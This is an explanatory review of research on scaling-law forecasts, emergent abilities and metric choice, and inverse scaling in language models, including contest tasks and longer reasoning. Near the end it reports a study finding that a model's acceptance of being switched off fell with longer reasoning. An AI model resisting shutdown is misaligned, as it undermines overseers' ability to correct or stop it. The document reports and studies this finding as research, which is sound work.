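A scaling law is useful because it predicts the results of large training runs from small ones, so the natural held-out test is to fit it to the small runs and predict the largest. The test should compare its predictions with those of a power law without a floor and a crude forecast, such as no improvement in loss. For the arbitrary-parameter baseline, the analyst can look for other constants that fit the small runs about as well and see how much their predictions vary.

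Comparing a scaling law's predictions with a crude forecast matters because loss changes slowly. In Epoch AI's refit, raising compute from 10²¹ to 10²² operations lowers the loss from about 2.31 to 2.14. A forecast of no improvement would be off by only 8%, so a scaling law's error of a few percent is less impressive than it sounds.

In a small test of this kind, Porian and colleagues trained a model with 901 million parameters on about three times the compute of their largest earlier budget, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted curve. A power law with a floor extrapolated well for their tuned runs but poorly for the others. The smoothness of a scaling law may therefore depend partly on researchers tuning every model equally well.

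Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, ran a larger comparison at Meta. They questioned the Chinchilla formula's assumption that the penalties for size and data simply add up, and proposed

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k.

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. Any other value makes the benefit of more data depend on the model's size, as it did in one of the 2020 formulas. They compared both versions with Farseer, a 2025 formula with more free parameters, on 404 runs from the Farseer project and 134 of their own. The table shows the average percentage error on the largest runs, which exceeded the fitted range in both model size and data.

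| Formula | R² within range, Farseer runs | Error on largest Farseer runs | R² within range, Meta runs | Error on largest Meta runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.995 | 2.46% | 0.992 | 5.17% |
| Farseer | 0.982 | 2.43% | 0.967 | 3.98% |
| Skaling | 0.998 | 2.31% | 0.998 | 0.70% |

On Meta's runs, the Chinchilla formula and the new one had nearly the same R², but their errors on the largest runs differed by a factor of seven. The Chinchilla formula's error of 5.17% was not far below the 8% error from predicting no improvement, though that comparison is rough because the models and text differ. On the Farseer runs, the three formulas performed almost equally well. The Farseer formula had the most parameters and often did worst, so extra parameters did not guarantee better predictions.

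The evidence for the new formula is promising but limited. There were only seven of the largest runs in one data set and three in the other, and Videau and colleagues designed the formula after studying the pattern of errors in the Farseer runs. Still, its advantage grew when they fitted the formulas only to runs that used little compute. The Chinchilla formula then missed the largest runs by 9.8% and 14.6%, and the new one by 1.5% and 1.2%. The two formulas also differ by a factor of 100 on the best number of tokens per parameter at the scale of today's largest models. Data on small models can thus support the same smooth curve while leaving the best split between tokens and parameters at large scale uncertain.

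Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the arbitrary-parameter baseline to the Chinchilla formula. They fitted the formula in the standard way to each of four published sets of runs, including Epoch AI's reconstruction. Then they searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute required to reach a given target loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

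Part of this spread came from careless fitting. The standard procedure, which keeps the best result from many initial guesses, gave errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But better fitting does not remove the problem. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves within 1% of the best possible fit that differed 75-fold in the compute required.

These factors are the extremes of what the data allow, not typical forecast errors, and they look larger because loss barely falls with added compute once it is already low. In Epoch AI's refit, starting from a loss of 2.0, 14 times as much compute lowers the loss by about 3%, and 146 times as much lowers it by about 5%. A law can therefore predict the loss of a much larger model to within a few percent and still give a poor estimate of the compute needed to reach a particular loss.

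## Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

An emergent ability is one that small language models lack and large ones have. Scaling laws describe a loss that falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on some tasks stay at the level of guessing across many model sizes and then rise sharply. Researchers from Google and other institutions collected dozens of examples in 2022. A year later, three Stanford researchers argued that scoring rules and small test sets had produced many of the jumps. Later experiments support this argument for many tasks, but a few jumps remain under smoother scoring. The dispute matters for safety because a dangerous ability might appear in a large model without any sign in smaller ones.

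### The 2022 claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, added that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. They plotted eight examples from five families of models. The tasks included two- and three-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and the MMLU exam questions. They also included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands what a word means in a given sentence.

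The jumps look sudden partly because developers train models in only a few sizes. The table shows six jumps and, for each, the growth in training compute between the two neighbouring models. LaMDA and PaLM are Google language models.

| Task | Family | Largest model near chance (parameters) | Next model, above chance | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 1.9× |
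| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 69 billion | 5× |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9× |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14× |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43× |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66× |

Only GPT-3's arithmetic jump happened within a doubling of compute. Gopher's jump between 7 and 280 billion parameters would look the same if its score had climbed steadily between those sizes.

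Wei and colleagues also sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench by hand. They classed 67 as emergent and 58 as smoothly improving. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these patterns. Two of the researchers had to agree on every task they labelled emergent, but the labels still depend on what counts as "near chance". They classed a task about the periodic table as smoothly improving, but their critics later used it as an example of a published emergent ability.

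The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not.

Wei and colleagues warned that giving credit only for an exact match could make gradual improvement look like emergence. They measured loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved with model size even among small models whose usual scores were near chance. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain emergence, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right.

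### Ten tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about scoring into a mathematical model. Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is

p^L.

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives the following results.

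| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of an exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Between the first two rows, the model goes from five wrong tokens to two, but its exact-match score stays close to zero. Between the last two, it makes less than one fewer error on average, yet the score rises by 55 percentage points. An analyst who looks only at exact matches will see little progress and then a sudden jump.

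A model's chance p of getting a single token right is e^(−loss). If it gets each token right or wrong independently, its chance of matching an L-token answer exactly is e^(−L × loss). If the loss falls as a power of model size, the exact-match score stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs. For longer answers, the climb starts at a larger model size. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the independence assumption is false. For instance, a model that has learned to carry digits in addition will tend to get several digits right together.

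Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is a single choice. A model gets the point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises gradually with the logarithm of model size but the model is marked only on whether that score has passed a threshold. Each question then flips from wrong to right at a single size. A test with many questions will still improve gradually if their thresholds are spread out, so thresholds alone produce a sharp jump only when many questions flip at about the same size.

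### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and pictures

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways, starting with GPT-3 and its variant InstructGPT on two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores jumped as model size increased when answers were four or five digits long. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct an answer, the models improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions, and with the larger test every model scored above chance even under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as p^L implies.

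OpenAI offered only four of these models to the public, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model, which made GPT-3's arithmetic jump so sudden in the 2022 plot, was not among them. Four points can show that small models were improving, but not that the improvement was smooth across the 26-fold gap between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues next surveyed BIG-Bench to test whether abilities emerge under any reasonable metric, as they should if something in the models causes them. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they computed an emergence score, which is the total change in performance divided by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. More than 92% of the examples of emergence that Wei had labelled by hand used exact match or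 multiple-choice grading.

The 92% should be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics. If nine tasks in ten used them, about 90% of emergent abilities would fall under them by chance. A permutation test that shuffled the "emergent" labels among the tasks would show whether 92% is more than chance would produce. The emergence score can also mislead if most of the small models score exactly zero, because the typical step is then zero, and dividing by it makes even a modest rise look enormous.

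Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to show emergent abilities, this time using the Brier score. This score sums the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so it changes continuously with those probabilities. The jumps disappeared, although other researchers later disputed what this meant.

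For the last test, they produced emergence on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported it. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters when they gave a network credit only for classifying every character in a set correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric can create a jump, but not that any particular jump in a language model arose this way.

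Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) made their conclusions more cautious between the preprint and the published version. They first wrote that researchers' metrics create emergent abilities, but later wrote that the choice of metric can explain them and that large language models may still have real ones.

### Scores of zero

A small test hides weak abilities. Suppose a model answers 0.1% of questions of some kind correctly. On a test of 200 such questions, the probability that it gets none right is

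0.999^200 ≈ 0.82.

The model will therefore usually score zero, and an analyst will record the ability as absent. The analyst would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one correct answer.

A model can score zero out of 200 even if it gets most tokens right. A model with a true success rate of 1.5% would still score zero about 5% of the time. If the answers have ten tokens, that success rate corresponds to getting each token right about 66% of the time.

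On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the guessing rate instead of zero, and a guesser's score can land above or below it. The BIG-Bench task on logical arguments, one of those Wei and colleagues plotted, has only 32 questions. With four options per question, a guesser's score on a test of that length has a standard deviation of nearly 8 percentage points around 25%, so an improvement from 25% to 30% would be indistinguishable from noise.

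Searching many tasks also makes it more likely that a jump will appear by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues counted at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families in BIG-Bench, which multiply to about 88,000 combinations, although they gave the total as about a million. The real number is smaller because no task uses every metric, but the published examples are still the sharpest from a long list.

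### A null model for a jump

The null model for a jump should be a smooth curve, converted to scores using the same metric and the same number of test questions as the real data. A straight line through the scores is a poor null model because nobody expects exact-match scores to rise in a straight line.

To build this simulated null, the analyst fits a curve to a continuous measure of performance on the task, such as the loss per token, and uses it to calculate each model's chance of passing a question under the real scoring rule. The simulated results should also vary as much as repeated training runs of the same model size would. A suitable test statistic is the largest rise in score between neighbouring models. If the real task had the sharpest rise of 200 tasks, each simulation should generate 200 tasks and use the sharpest for comparison.

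An invented example, using five of GPT-3's real sizes, shows what such a null model can produce. Suppose the loss per token on some task is 0.2 at 175 billion parameters and halves with each tenfold increase in model size. Each answer is ten tokens long, and the test has 200 questions.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance of getting each token right | Chance of an exact match | Expected correct answers out of 200 |
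|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 billion | 1.30 | 27% | 0.0002% | 0.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.87 | 42% | 0.02% | 0.0 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.53 | 59% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 13 billion | 0.44 | 65% | 1.3% | 2.5 |
| 175 billion | 0.20 | 82% | 13% | 27 |

On an ordinary chart, four models appear to score near zero and the fifth scores much higher, although the loss follows a power law exactly. A published jump of this size on such a task would therefore not be evidence against smooth improvement. A jump from 0% to 60% between the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters would be evidence against it, because the expected rise there under this null model is less than one percentage point.

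Schaeffer and colleagues drew curves from a similar model, but called the match with the data only qualitative. They could not rescore the answers of PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because those models were private at the time and they could not query them. Without the outputs or the loss on each task, an analyst has to guess the underlying curve, and a flexible enough curve could explain almost any jump.

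### Exact success and partial credit

Even if a jump is unsurprising under this test, the ability may still be new in a practical sense. Wei pointed out in the 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary. In the invented example above, the largest model answers 27 questions and the smallest answers none, and a user would notice the difference.

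Wei also objected that a smooth curve drawn afterwards is not a forecast. Loss had improved among the small models in his team's data, but the team could not tell from this when the exact-match score would rise. He wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict the scores people care about, and that finding a measure that did would be very significant. This criticism was fair in 2023, because predicting an exact-match score from p^L requires knowing how the loss on that task will continue to fall.

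Some of Wei's other evidence is weaker. His team found that scores on three text-generation tasks still jumped under metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words and phrases in an answer with a reference. But Schaeffer and colleagues simulated both metrics and found that scores fall steeply as the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%. BLEU, in its usual form, gives zero to any answer with fewer than four words, even a perfect one.

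A better example is the phonetic transliteration task, where Wei noted a large kink in the loss itself, which the scoring rule cannot have caused. The simulated test for a bend described earlier could show whether the kink is larger than noise would produce, but Wei did not report such a test.

Researchers have sometimes misjudged why part of a curve is flat. GPT-3 failed at Word in Context at every size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

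### Jumps under continuous metrics

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, did 28 smaller training runs, and tested the resulting models on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. On eight of these, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and the GSM8K school maths problems in both languages. On these, every model stayed near chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

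The threshold also appeared under continuous metrics. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability the models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score improved before that point, but Du and colleagues argued that this was not learning. On a four-option test, a model that always answers A with certainty gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. Lower is better, so the score can halve without the model learning anything about the questions. Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had rescored. As they read the published chart, only the largest model did better than guessing.

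Wei and colleagues had found part of the reason in 2022. On three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the right and wrong options fell together as models grew, and the two separated only at the size where accuracy began to rise. A language model can learn what plausible answers look like long before it learns which one is right. In that case, the probability of the right answer rises smoothly with model size, but the ability to tell it from the wrong ones appears only in larger models.

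Du and colleagues' result counts against the view that every jump comes from a discontinuous metric. It also changes the original claim, because the three model sizes reached the threshold at about the same loss. A model with 1.5 billion parameters could gain the ability if it trained on enough data, so the ability was not exclusive to large models. They read the threshold from plots and did not compare it with a smooth curve plus noise. The threshold loss of 2.2 also depends on their training text and tokenizer, so other developers cannot simply adopt it.

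Other work describes changes that no choice of metric would remove. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has at least a certain number of layers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Both papers study small or artificial cases, so they show that thresholds are possible but not how common they are in large models. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that metrics explain some reported cases of emergence but not all.

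### One training run per size

Charts of emergence usually show a single training run for each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues examined how much runs of the same size can differ in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not.

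The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A chart with one run per size could show a sudden jump if the run came from the failing cluster at one size and the successful cluster at the next. With other seeds, the chart looked smooth. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average changed more gently. The clusters themselves changed abruptly only once, when models reached the minimum size for success and the first successful runs appeared.

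The two clusters persisted when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They then tested a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They made 80 copies, randomly reset parts of each copy's last layers, and continued training on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored near 0% on MMLU because they never learned to answer in the required format, and the others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. A statistical test on the losses rejected the null model in which all runs form a single cluster (p < 0.001). All copies of a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored around 25% or better.

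These jumps were real in that each model either had the skill or lacked it. But they involved toy tasks and partly reset models, because training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much. On MMLU, the clusters mostly separated models that could use the answer format from models that could not, which is a much simpler ability than answering exam questions.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such jumps during training. They used Pythia, a set of open language models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Some of the smaller models never learned a task that required repeating a sequence, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability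 of the correct token stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

A chart of probability could hide progress, since a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand looks flat. Baherwani and colleagues have better evidence from inside the models. The jump coincided with a change in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it, the earlier model gained most of the ability. This is strong evidence of a sudden change within one training run. It is weaker evidence for jumps between model sizes, because the average over ten seeds improved more gradually.

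### Forecasting scores from smaller models

Developers may need to forecast what a larger model will be able to do, whatever the shape of the performance curve. A year after the first study, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that continuous metrics were not enough to make such forecasts. They tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely performance on each question followed training compute.

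On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer was strongly correlated with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed options reduced that share of questions to about 40%. Accuracy was even less predictable, and the Brier score did not restore the relationship. Predicting performance therefore requires knowing how the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers will change, as well as how fast the probability of the right answer will grow.

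Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more favourable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of benchmark accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute if the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed. The p^L model implies the same shape, because its logarithm of accuracy is −L times the loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on earlier models' results to extrapolate scores on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. By contrast, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that scores on some tasks move up and down as models grow.

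Benchmarks on which small models score zero are the hardest to forecast because those scores show no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making the questions easier. They showed models part of a worked solution, showed them the solution with a random share of its words hidden, or blended the models' predictions with those of a stronger model. Each method allows the amount of help to vary from none to a great deal. With enough help, even weak models score above zero, and their scores rise smoothly as the help increases.

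Delphi, a series of similar models trained with increasing amounts of compute, scored near zero on GSM8K up to 10²² operations. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a single S-shaped curve relating scores to both compute and the amount of help, then used it to predict scores with no help. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, and blending in a stronger model, they predicted the score of a model with a thousand times more compute to within 3 percentage points of its actual 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three hard benchmarks, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

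This is the best answer so far to Wei's objection that smooth measures did not predict jumps. It also suggests that the small models' scores of zero hid useful information about the larger models. But the method needs worked solutions or a stronger model, which a developer at the frontier may not have. Van Adrichem and colleagues also chose the form of their curve after seeing the largest models' scores, so forecasting a model that nobody has trained would be a harder test.

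## Inverse scaling: declines that reversed in larger models

Inverse scaling is the claim that larger language models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks, the opposite of emergent abilities. A contest in 2022 collected eleven such tasks, and most of the declines held in models from several companies. Researchers at Google then ran the tasks on a model trained with about five times as much compute, and scores kept declining on only four of them. The contest's organisers had picked the tasks because scores fell over the range of sizes then available, and trends picked this way will often reverse.

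### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models are trained to predict text, which is not quite what their users want. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues suspected that better prediction might make models worse at some tasks, and ran a public contest to find examples, described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). Each entry included at least 300 questions with answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot of how four sizes of GPT-3 scored on it. The organisers received 99 entries over two rounds. They awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000 each, but no second prizes and no grand prize of $100,000, partly because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would cause harm in practice.

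Judges scored the entries partly on how straight and steep the decline was. The organisers also ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, including Gopher and Chinchilla, to guard against tasks that exploited a quirk of GPT-3. Other tests used GPT-2, Meta's OPT models, and versions of GPT-3 and Anthropic's models trained further to be helpful. The models' training compute ranged from about 4 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10²³ operations. Crowd workers answered a sample of questions from each winning task and agreed with the answer key at least 98% of the time. The check was needed because any easy quiz with its answers reversed would show inverse scaling.

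McKenzie and his co-authors proposed four causes:

- Larger models may hold more strongly to what they have memorised. In a task called Redefine, the prompt sets π to 462 and asks for its first digit.
- They may imitate human mistakes in the training text, such as errors in logic.
- They may solve an easier task that resembles the real one. NeQA inserts "not" into ordinary quiz questions, and larger models often answer the original question.
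- They may pick up a misleading pattern from correct examples in the prompt.

### A bet judged by its outcome

Hindsight Neglect, one of the winning tasks, shows how the last of these causes can lower a score. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5, and the model must say whether he made the right decision. The expected value of the bet is

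0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −46.70 dollars,

so the answer is no. Before the question, the prompt gives ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. Two rules fit these examples equally well: judge a bet by its expected value, or judge it by its outcome. Only the test question separates them.

A model that guesses will score 50%, one that judges by outcome will score 0%, and one that uses expected value will score 100%. If a model applies the expected-value rule to a share e of the questions and the outcome rule to a share o, and guesses the rest, its expected score is

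½ + (e − o) / 2.

Very small models use neither rule and score about 50%. Judging by outcome is easier, so o grows first and the score drops, recovering only when e catches up. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored 20%, so it used the outcome rule on at least 60% of the questions. A score far below chance therefore indicates that the model has learned something, although not what the test was meant to measure.

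### PaLM, GPT-4 and better prompts

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested four sizes of PaLM on all eleven tasks. Training the largest took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with 5.6 × 10²³ for the contest model that used the most compute. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except for Prompt Injection, where it shows loss and lower is better.

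| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Trend, as labelled by Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Rising |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
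| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Declining |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Declining |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Declining |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Declining |

Performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept declining on four, and rose throughout on Repetitive Algebra. But these labels overstate both the recoveries and the declines. On four of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest model still did worse than the smallest. One of these is Modus Tollens, where the right answer is always "Yes", so the smallest model could score 100% by favouring that word. Among the four declining tasks, only Redefine got worse at every step. The loss on Prompt Injection improved in the largest model, much as scores did on the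 U-shaped tasks.

Only the 540-billion-parameter model exceeded the contest's compute range, so the out-of-sample evidence comes from a single training run. Wei and his co-authors thought that every task might contain an easier distracting task, as in the bet example, but called this speculative.

Small changes to the prompt also changed the trends. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the trends on the four tasks with declining scores became U-shaped or flat. On Pattern Match Suppression, which asks a model to break a repeating pattern, the largest model's score rose from 0.1% to 24.4%. Those examples varied from question to question, but with one fixed example its score was 0.2%. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the fixed example raised the largest model's score on NeQA from 61.7% to 89.0%, but lowered it on Sig Figs, a rounding task, from 72.8% to 32.5%.

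The analysis went through several corrections. The first version of the preprint used altered prompts, which the team later replaced with the contest's own. In the second version, two of PaLM's scores were swapped by mistake, so it reported one U-shaped task too few.

The organisers later obtained results for GPT-4 on five tasks. It was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, and did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM had not recovered. Results on Pattern Match Suppression were mixed. On Memo Trap, which asks for a new ending to a famous phrase, GPT-4 did worse than guessing and worse than every GPT-3 model. OpenAI reported that accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3, fell again with GPT-3.5, and then rose to 100% with GPT-4. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that scaling trends were less reliable for predicting larger models than people had thought.

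### Reversals to expect from selection

The most extreme cases in a noisy set tend to be less extreme when measured again, because the luck that made them stand out does not repeat. This is regression to the mean. Noise from the limited number of questions was probably a minor factor here, because a score near 50% on 300 questions has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and many of the declines were much larger and appeared in several families of models.

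The limited range of model sizes was a bigger source of chance results. Scores on some tasks may rise and fall as models grow, and the contest selected tasks whose scores happened to fall over the sizes people could test. The private models could not correct for this, because they stopped at about the same compute as the public ones. The organisers also tested Anthropic's models at 15 points during training, and the score on Modus Tollens changed direction several times at every model size.

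Simple null models can estimate how many reversals to expect. Suppose first that each score is an independent random draw, unrelated to model size. Four scores fall at every step in 1 of their 24 possible orders, so about four of 99 entries would show a perfect decline by chance. A fifth score is equally likely to take any of the five ranks, so it would continue the decline in 20% of the selected tasks and reverse it in the other 80%.

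Another null model treats scores as a random walk, in which three falls in a row happen one time in eight and the next step goes up half the time. Seven or more of eleven tasks would then improve in a larger model 27% of the time. Wei's team labelled seven tasks U-shaped or rising, which is about what selection alone could produce. However, the largest PaLM model beat the next largest on ten of the eleven tasks, and using that count as the test statistic gives a p-value of 0.006. Two of those ten improvements were smaller than one percentage point.

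Neither null model accounts for the tendency of most scores to improve with model size. If scores rise at 80% of steps up in model size, three falls in a row happen less than 1% of the time, so 99 random entries would yield about one such run. But entrants could try ideas on GPT-3 and drop the ones that failed, so nobody knows how many ideas the 99 entries came from.

A proper simulated null would go as follows:

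1. Generate random smooth curves of score against compute, with the same average rise as tasks that nobody selected for their trend.
2. Turn them into scores for the model sizes in the contest. Different families should get similar but not identical curves, because models trained on similar text make similar mistakes.
3. Keep the curves that the judges would have rewarded.
4. Count how many of these rise at PaLM's largest size, and how steeply.

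Neither team reported a simulation of this kind. It could show that the reversals were unsurprising, but it would not disprove the earlier declines.

### Other studies that select by trend

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its questions by difficulty. On the hardest questions, performance fell and then rose as compute increased. On the easiest, it rose, fell and rose again. They argued that these trends cancel out at first, which would explain why overall scores stay flat before an emergent jump.

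However, they counted a question as hard if models below the size at which performance jumped had done badly on it. The smallest models spread their probability almost evenly over the options, while somewhat larger ones develop preferences, and the questions on which those preferences happen to be wrong are counted as hard. Performance on these questions will dip in the size range used for sorting and tend to recover outside it, even if the preferences are arbitrary. Using half of the models to sort the questions and the other half to draw the curves would reduce this effect. Some of the dip is probably real. For example, on a question about where heat "doesn't flow from", small models preferred an answer that would be right without the "doesn't".

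*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar selection, counting a problem as inverse scaling if small models' average accuracy on it was higher than large models'. If the two groups were equally good, small models would score higher on about half the problems where the groups differed. A second run on the selected problems would then show a smaller gap, whatever else the researchers had changed.

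Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for inverse scaling in standard tests of models that take both images and text. They made 10,434 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same family, each on one type of question. In 375 comparisons, or 3.6%, the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly. Of these, 133 had a p-value below 0.05. If the larger models had been no better than the smaller ones, up to about 520 of all the comparisons would have reached that threshold by chance. Saxena and colleagues called the p-values exploratory because they had used the same data to choose the cases.

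The strongest cases of inverse scaling are too lopsided to be due to chance. On a set of questions about spotting faked images, a model with 2 billion parameters correctly answered 30 questions that a model with 30 billion got wrong, and there were none the other way round. If each model were equally likely to be correct when only one was right, the chance of this result would be about one in a billion. But the larger model uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so its effective size advantage is small. Where inverse scaling appeared, 87% of the curves both rose and fell as model size increased.

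### Accuracy and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have also improved results by letting models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which more reasoning made answers worse. For example, one type of question mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant sentences about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer.

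The results depended on how they varied the length of the reasoning. In the first method, they told each model how much to reason. In the second, they collected five answers to every question and ranked them from shortest to longest. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell with length for all nine models under the second method, but under the first it rose for four and was mostly noisy for the rest. Ranking answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but a model may also write more because it has already made a mistake. The first method therefore comes closer to testing whether length itself lowers accuracy.

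Selection matters here too. Gema's team designed the tasks to produce declines, and found none on four standard sets of arithmetic problems. They also ran 15 tests of attitudes relevant to AI safety and focused on one about being switched off, because its trends were clearest. With longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while the share for OpenAI's o3 rose slightly. Running 15 tests on nine models gave 135 chances to find a trend, and the team described most of the trends as weak or noisy.

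They also gave nine of the eleven prize-winning tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. Accuracy mostly stayed flat or rose with longer reasoning, and all three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens.

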